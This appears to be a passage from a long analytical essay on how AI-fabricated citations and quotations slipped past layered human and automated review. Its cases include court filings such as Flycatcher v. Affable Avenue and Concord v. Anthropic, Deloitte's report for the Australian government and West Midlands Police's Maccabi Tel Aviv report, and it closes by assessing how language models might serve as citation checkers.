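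Mason nevertheless cited the ban in July as his reason for not suspecting an invented case. A ban can deserve some credit for preventing errors if people follow it, but Mason also treated it as a reason not to look for them, so his review could not help once Malaty had broken the rule. In LOPA terms, his review was a second layer that depended on the first, the ban. A ban may also make review harder, because a lawyer who breaks it has good reason not to mention that her citations came from a chatbot.

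### The fourteen misstatements

At the July hearing, Mason insisted three times that the problem was limited to one case. Five days later, the plaintiffs asked for sanctions and listed fourteen places where the post-trial motion cited cases for points they did not support. CHA agreed to withdraw six of them. Cushing discussed five in detail. In one, the motion said that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a reduction of excessive damages, but the court had expressly refused to order one. In another, the damages in the cited case had been too low. A third case, cited on reducing an award for pain and suffering, had never gone to trial. Cushing called these "non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings" and later referred to all fourteen as misrepresentations.

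The two earlier motions also contained false quotations and miscited cases, and one cited a second nonexistent decision, First Chicago Bank v. Brandwein.

The firm blamed AI for only the two invented cases and did not explain the other errors. Many of those may also have come from ChatGPT, since Malaty had used it on all three motions, but the order does not establish this. If people made them, the review looks worse, because misreading a real case is an ordinary mistake that partners were checking each other's briefs for long before chatbots existed.

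Mason argued that lead counsel cannot read every case his partners cite. Cushing answered that a reasonable inquiry must at least include reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the trial's central evidentiary dispute. Mason needed to look up only one case, Mack, to meet this standard, and he would have found it missing.

Cushing was more concerned about what happened after the plaintiffs' warning. The firm had 58 days before the July hearing to read the other authorities, and apparently nobody did. It had traced the error to Malaty and fired her in June, but it did not tell the court that she had used ChatGPT on two more motions. The firm treated the error as a problem with one citation, but the warning was also a reason to check everything else she had drafted and everything the same reviewers had approved.

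He ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason $10,000. Together these sums cover the 59.5 hours the plaintiffs' lawyer spent on the matter, at $1,000 an hour. The ABA Journal's headline, *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, mentions only the fake case, which understates the reasons for the penalty. Malaty, Woods and O'Connell paid nothing because Rule 137, the Illinois counterpart of Rule 11, applies to the person who signs. Cushing advised firms to file documents over the signature of the lawyer who did the work or actively supervised it. That would put the duty on someone who could know whether anyone had opened the cases.

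### Sullivan & Cromwell's two layers

Unlike Goldberg Segalla, which seems to have assigned the check to nobody, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers who used AI to verify the output themselves. The firm also had a separate process for reviewing citations, but errors got past both checks.

Sullivan & Cromwell represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, and on 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion for them in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan. Nine days later one of its lawyers, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn that the motion contained AI hallucinations. His letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), is the firm's own account, addressed to a judge who could punish it, but it is useful because few organisations have described their controls in such detail after a failure.

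Lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. The modules cover fabricated citations and include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently. Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review then missed both the AI errors and other errors that seemed at least partly manual.

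The policy on verifying AI output was a skipped control. The citation review is harder to classify. Dietderich's wording suggests that it took place, but he does not say who did it, whether they opened the sources, or whether they knew that a colleague had used AI. If they assumed that a trained lawyer had already verified the output, the second layer depended on the first, as in Chicago. But this is conjecture, and haste would explain the result equally well. An emergency motion puts the drafter and the reviewer under the same deadline, which can also make them miss the same errors.

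The firm could show that its lawyers had finished their training, but Dietderich mentions no record of who had opened the sources cited in a particular filing.

A schedule attached to the letter has 21 entries for the emergency motion, but some correct several errors, so the total number of errors is higher. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 inaccuracies in the motion, but 42 is the number of entries for all the filings in the schedule, including two witness declarations. The motion's entries range from a wrong page number or cross-reference to altered quotations and a decision cited with the wrong volume and year. The firm did not mark which ones came from AI, so the schedule does not show how many were hallucinations.

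Dietderich believes that AI played no part in the errors in the other 21 entries, and he describes nearly all of them as clerical or non-substantive. If he is right, the firm's ordinary citation review let through wrong page numbers and report titles even where nobody had used a chatbot. A reviewer who compares each reference with its source should notice many of these errors, so their number suggests that reviewers often did not make that comparison. Reviewers may, however, take less care over a paragraph number in a declaration than over a case in a motion.

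The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors in the motion and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Dietderich learned of them a week after the filing.

### Judicial orders issued before review

Judges' chambers also have several reviewers. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders that contained AI errors. After questions from Senator Charles Grassley, both judges explained the errors in letters to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, among other errors.

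In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals (2025) issued an opinion in a securities case against the company CorMedix, then withdrew it after defence lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July, about three weeks later. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, against the policies of both the school and the judge's chambers, though the chambers policy was only verbal at the time. Neals wrote that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking tools, but that this one was an early draft that should never have reached the docket.

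Judge Henry Wingate (2025) of Mississippi gave a very similar explanation for a temporary restraining order of 20 July. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it, and someone docketed the draft before the usual levels of review. The defendants asked him to clarify and correct the order, and he replaced it three days after issuing it.

If these accounts are accurate, the errors got through because the reviewers never saw the drafts. Several levels of review give no more protection than one if a document can bypass them all at once. A risk analysis that credited each level separately would have overlooked the step they all depended on, getting the draft to the reviewers. Neither judge explains how an unreviewed draft reached the docket, so the weakness in that step remains unclear.

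Neals's chambers already had a rule against using generative AI for research, so it is hard to accept his description of the experience as "unforeseeable". He may not have foreseen, though, that an intern would break the rule and that the draft would also escape review.

Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put his AI policy in writing and says he strengthened the review. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and all cited cases to be printed from Westlaw and attached to the final draft. The printing requirement is the better of the two, because nobody can print an invented case from Westlaw and a missing printout is easy to see. In Mata, Schwartz was free to choose the source, so ChatGPT could supply the missing opinions. But Wingate's printing requirement would not have stopped the July order unless the person who docketed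 it had also refused a draft without attachments.

### Local counsel

Courts generally require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a locally admitted one. This adds a second reviewer, but often one who joined the case late and did none of the research.

Keckley (2026) reported for Law360 in November that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware had found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two of them. Local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. This may have helped the judge decide who should answer for the brief, but it did not give him more time to check it. A firm that relies on local counsel as a safeguard would have to know when they will receive the brief and how long they need to check it.

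Local counsel in a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) also had little time. His co-counsel engaged him on 21 October 2025, and by 30 October he had signed and filed a motion and the judge had granted it. The judge found several false citations in memoranda that the two lawyers filed.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) describes Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi case in which briefs citing invented cases carried the signatures of local counsel on both sides. The plaintiff's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, received drafts from her out-of-state colleague and discussed their substance with her but did not check the citations. The city's local lawyer, Mark McClinton, had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and she added it to the new ones without telling him about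 them. The court automatically notified him of each filing, and he later acknowledged that he should have looked at the briefs then.

Ridgeway read the drafts, but in a way that could not detect an invented case. McClinton was named on the signature page but did not review the briefs. Someone who saw two names on each brief could not have known which of these had happened, or whether the second lawyer had checked it properly. Judge Sharion Aycock found Ridgeway and McClinton negligent but not in bad faith, fined them $1,000 each and removed them from the case. She fined the two lawyers who had drafted the briefs $2,500 and $3,500.

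### Personal fault and system design

In a ruling excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a judge wrote that any first-semester law student knows to make sure that an authority supports the point. The lawyer, Mr Rajan, had nearly forty years' experience but pleaded that he did not normally practise law. He relied on local counsel to manage his court filings. Such cases can seem to be the fault of careless lawyers who skipped an easy check that was clearly their duty, and to have little to do with how firms arrange their reviews.

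Much of this view is right. Searching for Mack would have taken a few minutes, and Malaty had warned other lawyers in print about the same risk she took. Cushing observed that these duties are centuries older than AI. Holding one person answerable also has a practical benefit, because if the fault lies with the team, each member has one more reason to think that somebody else is checking. Goldberg Segalla argued that it was reasonable for Mason to delegate tasks and trust his partners. Cushing replied that a lawyer with plenty of help is still responsible for what he signs, and a rule that excused Mason would have rewarded the arrangement that let the errors through.

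But a risk analysis has to estimate how often people will omit the check, and blaming them does not change that number. In Chambers's petrol example, each operator who connects the wrong tank may be at fault, but the plant still needs protection against an overfill. Likewise, if a lapse recurs even though people have been told to avoid it, an organisation should assume it will happen again and arrange its other controls accordingly.

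There is good evidence that the lapse recurs. It happened at a firm with mandatory training, at another whose ban had just ended, and in the chambers of a judge who prohibited AI research. Cushing wrote that earlier sanctions orders "have not stemmed the tide". Rajan had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions by the time of his hearing, though perhaps not all of it for false citations. In spring 2026, the Global Legal Post reported 1,334 cases worldwide, citing a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* also reports that sanctions have failed to stop the errors, but concludes that the burden remains with the lawyer who signs.

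These figures show that a policy requiring the check doesn't guarantee that it happens. They don't show that lapses are common, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period.

Checking whether a case exists is easy, but checking whether dozens of real cases say what a brief claims is slow. The 59.5 hours in Jordan give some idea of how long this takes, although they include preparing the sanctions motion. Even the easy check is easy to skip on a busy day, because it rarely finds a problem.

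Leiske v. Kidd, another Delaware ruling from November 2026, shows how differently a court and a risk analyst may treat the same policy. It came from the state's Court of Chancery and is separate from the federal case Keckley reported. Five days after the plaintiffs filed a brief, their opponents pointed out what *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* describes as fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer blamed an oversight in a paralegal's citation check. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the corrected brief removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the opponents objected again, the plaintiffs' side defended the descriptions.

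The court sanctioned the partner who had signed. The fine was $2,500, according to *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026). The court did not penalize the partner's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and Legal 500 attributes this to the firm's clear policy on AI. That may be a fair way to divide blame, since the firm had told its lawyers what to do. But the outcome is not evidence that the policy works as a control, because nobody on the plaintiffs' side caught the errors before filing, and the correction left some of them in place.

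Some judges have begun to ask for procedures as well as impose penalties. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, Judge Julie Robinson fined four lawyers between $1,000 and $5,000 over one filing and spared a fifth. She also ordered one of the four to file a certificate explaining how his firm would ensure that future filings were accurate.

The value of such a certificate depends on what the procedures require. Most of the failures above would have satisfied a rule that two lawyers review each brief. A better procedure would assign one person to open every cited case and record having done so, and would block the filing if the record was incomplete. A second reviewer should then look up a sample of the citations in a legal database without first seeing the drafter's notes or the first reviewer's results. The second reviewer also needs enough time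 to do this and the authority to hold the brief back.

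## Asking a language model to check the text

Opening every case cited in a long brief can take hours, and a language model can go over the brief in seconds, so lawyers have an obvious reason to use one. But "AI checking" can mean asking a model whether its own answer is right, asking a second model, or running a program that looks up each citation in a database. How much to trust each method depends mostly on the evidence it uses.

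### What the different checks consult

Asking a chatbot whether a case it has just cited is real gives it no new evidence. Unless the chatbot runs a search, its reply comes from the training that produced the citation and from a conversation that already contains the citation. The best-known example is ChatGPT's assurance that "Varghese" was real. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues gives a reason to expect little from asking, since the model only repeats the task of sorting valid statements from errors.

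A self-check can still find faults that are visible in the text. A model might well detect that the plaintiff in "Varghese" changes name and complaint partway through. Asking the same question in several fresh conversations can also help, since a model that is guessing may answer differently each time, as the model that gave three different birthdays did. Changing answers are a good reason for suspicion, but getting the same answer each time proves little because a model can repeat a mistake.

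A second model, trained differently, may not share the drafting model's mistakes. Without a search, though, it also has only its training to rely on. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and obscure court decisions rarely appear in it. The second model may therefore accept an invented case that looks right or reject an obscure one that is real.

Suppose two AI checks each miss 20% of invented cases. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. But if the second check misses 70% of the cases the first one missed, both miss 14%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that a firm can't work out the combined miss rate from each model's individual rate. It would have to run both models on the same briefs and count the invented cases that both miss. The test should use citations that the drafting model invented, because those are the ones the checks will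 have to catch in practice.

A look-up program searches a legal database for each citation and compares the result with the brief. It doesn't need a language model, and it relies on records that the drafting model did not write. It can find only what the database covers, so a person should look further when a citation is not found.

The table sets out what one would expect from the evidence each check uses. The entries are not measured rates.

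| Check | Evidence | Nonexistent case | Misquotation | Misdescribed holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model, no search | Its training and the conversation | Unreliable | Unreliable | Mainly where the text contradicts itself |
| Second model, no search | Its own training and the draft | Unreliable, but may catch some | Unreliable | Some, for famous cases |
| Look-up program | A legal database | Good, where the database covers the court | Good, if it compares the quotation with the full text | None |
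| Model with the full decision in its prompt | The decision itself | Depends on where the text came from | Fairly good | Useful, but it can misread |

Many products combine these methods, and a chatbot with search may answer a given question without searching. A lawyer who buys an "AI cite checker" may not know which of the methods in the table it uses.

### Three rounds of AI review in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

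Steven Feldman, a lawyer, filed a brief in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. That August, he described under oath how he had checked it. He said he had found cases through Google and run some of his arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features. He then put the brief through a cite checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [it] through AI to check again". He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he had no time to go. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

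Feldman told the court that AI had hallucinated the cases, and also that the automated cite check had introduced wrong citations, which he mistook for corrections. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Failla accepted only the first explanation and called the second incoherent. Her opinion therefore establishes that AI produced the false citations and that Feldman never properly verified them. The claim that he did three rounds of review comes from Feldman himself, whom she largely disbelieved.

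If the three rounds took place, the programs either missed the invented cases or added some of them. It is unclear whether the programs could have caught them, because the opinion doesn't describe what Paxton AI or the last program compared the citations with. Feldman had told another lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations", so he apparently knew of at least one gap. A risk analyst who counted the three rounds as three layers of protection would have greatly overestimated them. If none of the programs opened the cited decisions, the rounds mostly repeated the same weak check.

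Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found the errors within two days of the filing. He counted at least thirteen nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. Feldman asked him to "run" a corrected draft. MacMull, and later Failla, understood this as a request to check its citations, and MacMull refused.

In his written response to the court, Feldman attributed a quotation to the Mata ruling. A Google search traced it to an article about Mata on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago case. Feldman said he had used NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies, to confirm that he was referring to his material correctly. If the article was among those documents, the tool could have found the quoted words there even though they were not Judge Castel's. A checker has to compare a quotation with the source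 the brief names to catch a misattribution.

The reply brief that Feldman proposed in August shows how looking up a citation can go wrong. It cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.", with a reporter number that leads to a page in an unrelated criminal appeal. Feldman defended the citation with a Google Scholar screenshot listing a real case called "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.". That case had a different number and concerned credit reporting, while his argument was about a New York consumer statute. He had meant to cite another Himmelstein case, which appeared at the top of the same search results. A program would have had to compare reporter numbers to catch the false citation, because a check that accepted similar names would have passed it. Failla concluded that AI had produced the citation and that Feldman had failed to verify it.

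On 5 February 2026 the judge struck Affable's motion papers and entered default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. She left the amount of damages for later. She found that Feldman knew that using AI in this way would generate faulty citations, or was aware of a high probability that it would. Even if she had believed everything he said about the AI review, he would still have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read.

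On 9 October 2026 Failla awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs for MacMull's work, according to the National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but she cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the fees claimed cover about 73 hours, including time spent on the fee request itself. Feldman argued that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, and Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report faulty citations.

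### A draft that changed after the check

In Brooks v. Lowe's, a Louisiana case, the plaintiff's lawyer, Paul Wilkins, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief. His law clerk discovered that it contained invented quotations. Wilkins showed Claude the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards wrote in his sanctions order of 18 May that Claude had instead made up more material, a description that gave The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) its title.

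Edwards found the errors himself while deciding the motion. Two citations did not fit the rule they were supposed to support, so he checked the others. In an earlier order in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Edwards (2026) listed seven quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. The decisions all exist, so a program that only looked up citations would have missed all seven.

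A program that compared each quotation with the full text would have flagged all seven. Edwards pointed to a substituted word in two of them, "policy" for "purpose" and "tortfeasor" for "defendant". A reader would be unlikely to notice either without the decision open beside the brief. The brief also cited Collins v. Wayne Corp. for a rule about earlier settlements and verdicts, which the decision has nothing to do with. Text comparison would not have caught that error, because someone had to read the decision to find it.

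The clerk had checked a draft that Wilkins did not file. A language model asked to correct a brief may rewrite the whole text, including passages that were already right, whereas a colleague who corrects three quotations by hand usually leaves the rest of the page unchanged. Someone therefore has to compare the versions and check whatever changed, or check all of the final text.

Wilkins tried to act on the clerk's warning, but he relied on Claude to repair its own work and did not check the new version. The clerk had just given him good evidence that Claude could not be trusted with quotations. Edwards found it "difficult to fathom" how Wilkins could then have relied on Claude alone.

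Edwards fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before future filings. That is the right time to check, provided nobody edits the brief afterwards.

Lawyers may not think of a late AI edit as drafting with AI. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a lawyer who declared that he had never intentionally used generative AI for legal research or drafting, apart from experiments with a Westlaw tool. He knew that models hallucinate and that his firm had a strict policy against such use. On the blog's reading of his declaration, he thought of his use as AI editing and did not connect it with the hallucination risk or the policy.

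### A formatting request in Concord v. Anthropic

A check after the AI edit can also miss the error, as one by Anthropic's lawyers did. In 2025 the company was defending a copyright case brought by Concord and other music publishers, and the sides disagreed about how many of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic had to hand over. Anthropic's data scientist Olivia Chen submitted a declaration proposing a 25% margin of error for a sample of these records. One footnote cited an article in the journal *The American Statistician*.

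The footnote, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), cited "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. No such article seems to exist. The footnote's link leads to a real article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, which has a different title.

Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, explained how this happened in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found the real article through Google, and she gave Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm's reviewers opened the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's statement. They corrected the volume and page numbers but missed the wrong title and authors. They also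 missed a wrong title for another source and an extra word in a company's name.

The link contains the journal's serial number and the year, but no title, authors, volume or pages, so Claude could have produced everything it got right without opening the article. This is inferred from the pattern of errors, as Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the page. If it did not, it had to guess the title and authors, even though the user seemed to have supplied all the evidence it needed.

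According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen wrote that it was unclear how the error "could have escaped correction" during the manual check. She struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

If the check took place as Dukanovic describes, the link may help explain why the reviewers missed the errors. It took them straight to the right article, so they did not need the title to find it and could concentrate on the content. Searching for the title would have shown the problem at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) reports that Google found no other reference to it. The reviewers may also have expected formatting to change the citation's punctuation but not its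 authors.

The publishers disputed even the part of the check that Latham said had succeeded. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) points out that Anthropic had called a 25% margin "widely accepted". The real article recommends a margin between 10% and 50%, which makes 25% a reasonable choice but doesn't show that most statisticians accept it. A person or model checking the citation can therefore find the claim supported or unsupported, depending on whether they test that 25% is reasonable or that it is widely accepted.

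Latham told the court that it had introduced "multiple levels of additional review". This deserves little credit until the firm says who will check which details against which sources. One reviewer checking each title and author list against the source would have been enough here.

### What would make a model a useful checker

A firm that uses a model for checking should probably give it only the questions that need a model. A database look-up can establish whether a case exists, and ordinary software can compare a quotation with the full text. These steps should catch the invented cases in Flycatcher and the seven false quotations in Brooks, provided the database holds the decisions. In Concord, software could have compared the title in the footnote with the title on the linked page.

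Checking whether a decision supports the point is harder, and a model could save a reviewer a lot of time on it. The software should fetch the decision from the database and put it in the model's prompt. If the drafting model supplies the text of the decision, it can invent that too, as ChatGPT did with the opinions in Mata. The checking model should quote the passage it relies on and give the page, so that a person can quickly confirm that it read the decision correctly.

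The checker should report errors and leave the repairs to someone else, because any citation it rewrites needs the same check as the original. It should also record which version of the document it examined and reopen the check when anyone changes a citation or quotation.

Before relying on such a tool, a firm should test it on briefs with known errors of each kind, including a quotation from a real case with one word changed and a real article attributed to the wrong authors. The test should also count false alarms. If the tool flags every bracket and ellipsis in a legitimate quotation, a busy lawyer will soon dismiss its warnings without reading them. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of court filings with AI errors, is testing his own AI tool for finding them. He told AFP that he could not guarantee it would make no mistakes, The Straits Times reports.

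## Expert reports, police intelligence and peer-reviewed papers

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up the cases the other side cites. Consultants' reports, police briefings and scientific papers usually have no reader with such a reason. Their reviewers are often very expert, but they judge whether the analysis is sound, whether an event is safe or whether a result is new. They can do that well without opening a single source, but would then miss any that were invented.

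### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review whether the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers did what law and policy required. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives the price as A$439,000. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

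Some of the works cited in the 141 footnotes of Deloitte's report do not exist. Deloitte cited a book on Centrelink, the welfare agency, in six places and attributed it to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who never wrote it. It also cited a nonexistent law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams. In the body of the report, it attributed a quotation to the judge in Amato v Commonwealth, a real case about the "robodebt" scheme of automated welfare debts. A journalist could not find the words in the judge's orders, which do not have the paragraphs Deloitte cited. Only the quotation and the case's citation were false, although Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* calls Amato a fabricated court case.

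Deloitte used AI for two different purposes, which press accounts tend to merge. In a letter to the Department of Finance of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said the employment department had agreed to the use of ChatGPT-based tools to analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of Amato and to "complete and format citations". The firm attributed the false citations to AI. Like the formatting request in Concord, the citation work may have looked clerical, but asking a model to complete a citation prompts it to generate whatever is missing.

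The corrected report discloses the first use, of a tool chain based on Azure OpenAI GPT-4o that the department had licensed. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review article, quotes the new wording. Deloitte's covering letter describes this addition but mentions no similar disclosure about the citations, so a reader of the corrected report could easily blame the wrong tool for them.

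Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. It told the Department of Finance that its staff had learned to check all AI output against the sources, and that their review had corrected some errors and missed others. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account describes an imperfect check and the second a skipped one, but they could both be true if someone looked over the AI output and a later, more senior review did not take place. Either way, nobody can have compared the Crawford book with its source, because no source existed.

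The department also looked at the footnotes before delivery. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), released under freedom of information law, includes an official's 1 July email to Deloitte listing twelve "formatting issues", nine of which were broken links. In the final version, the three footnotes whose links had led to missing pages begin with real documents, while the invented book and article had no links, so a link check could not have caught them. The official seems to have been checking the document's formatting rather than its evidence.

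A second release, also called *Documents released under FOI* (2025), contains the best evidence of what the department relied on. In September, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw wrote to Deloitte that the department had "expected the highest level of quality assurance". Her letter is weak evidence of what anyone believed in July, because she wrote it after the errors had become public and was asking for money back. But the formatting list suggests that the department had left Deloitte to check the sources.

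A welfare academic, whom Storyboard18 identifies as Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and contacted the Australian Financial Review. Its journalist questioned the department and Deloitte on 22 August. Crawford confirmed that she had not written the works. Few officials would have found her supposed book suspicious, but a specialist may well wonder why he has never heard of a colleague's book on his own subject. The academic could notice the errors only because he had access to the report.

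Deloitte first responded by drafting a press statement that said "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and by assuring the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the Amato quotation in the main text.

The replacement references are also odd. Deloitte replaced all six citations of the Crawford book with one chapter she wrote with two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with a real one on the office of the information commissioner. The AI tool may have garbled correct entries, but if it didn't, it looks as if Deloitte kept the sentences and looked for sources that might support them.

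Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. This may be largely right for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on law journals. Deloitte's claim is less reassuring for the legal argument, and the firm had to rewrite its summary of Amato.

Rishniw asked for a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the price. According to the Australian Greens' press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, officials confirmed the refund to the Senate. Rishniw also disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department what caused the errors, writing that nobody had mentioned AI.

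Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report before the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 after further corrections, according to its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### What a line-by-line check found

After the press enquiry, someone at the department checked the references one by one. The resulting table has 59 entries marked "Review required", 13 for an earlier statement of assurance and 46 for the final report. The entries vary widely in seriousness.

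| Reference | What the department noted | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford's book on Centrelink | Does not exist | Fabricated citation |
| Terry Carney's article on automating compliance | Could not find it; Deloitte pointed to a Carney article with another title in the same journal issue | Real article with a wrong title, or an invented one modelled on it |
| Article by "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles" | The first names are the wrong way round | Real source, misdescribed |
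| Ombudsman's report no. 3 of 2017 | It is no. 2 | A slip that a person or a model could make |
| Risk management policy of July 2014 | Updated in 2022 | Possibly out of date |
| Peter Davidson's paper on job services | Could not open it | No error established |

Describing all 59 entries as fabricated references would be a serious exaggeration. Seven of them concern the same Crawford book, and several others concern a publication date or a preferred form of citation.

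The department's check also missed errors. It corrected the first names of Vasarhelyi and Alles but not the title, which differs from that of the article it linked to. It flagged the wrong number on the ombudsman's report three times and marked the same mistake "Accurate" twice. It also passed a link that ended in several repetitions of the department's web domain joined by "+2", which looks like residue from a chatbot's list of sources, though neither side says so. An official looking specifically for bad references missed some, so a reader judging the recommendations would probably catch far fewer.

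### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa to bar all Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match on 6 November. The group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the decision rested on "a very careful assessment" of information and intelligence, the safeguard the force publicly claimed to have applied.

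In a written report for the group's meeting of 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023. No such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the report for the home secretary. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee from the force attributed the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination".

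The group had recommended the ban eight days earlier, so the match cannot have influenced that recommendation. The match was part of the material for the later review of the ban, which the chair had promised would be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and which left the ban in place.

Other AI material may have reached the chair before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes, partly from confidential evidence, that some of the force's claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. A police commander put questionable claims about Amsterdam in a letter to the chair on 10 October. The committee understands that an AI search produced some of them, but does not say which. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, although the commanders would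 have had them in mind. How much the AI material contributed to the ban is therefore uncertain.

The force took six weeks to tell Parliament how the West Ham match had got into its report. On 1 December Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. On 12 January he told the committee in a letter that it had come from Copilot. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him. But officers, who apparently had no permission to use Copilot, had by then disclosed its use within the force. Guildford's assurance depended on what his staff chose to tell him, and the committee criticised him for not looking into the evidence himself.

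Cooke found that some of the information in the report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure. The officer in charge of intelligence for the operation did not help prepare it. "As a result", he wrote, "the force didn't properly validate all the material it subsequently relied on." The force had skipped a control for that material. The committee was harsher and found that the force had failed to do even basic due diligence. A search of old fixture lists would have been enough to check the West Ham match.

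Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and connects only one of them, the West Ham match, with Copilot. The force wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The force also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into the river. The Dutch police knew of one person in the water, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. This bias may also help explain why nobody questioned Copilot's claims, which supported the same view of the Maccabi fans.

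The advisory group had to judge whether the match would be safe and on what conditions. It was reasonable for its members to trust the police on policing, and the committee accepts that they would not have wanted to second-guess a partner's information. But the group's review relied on the police for its facts, so it added little protection against false information from them.

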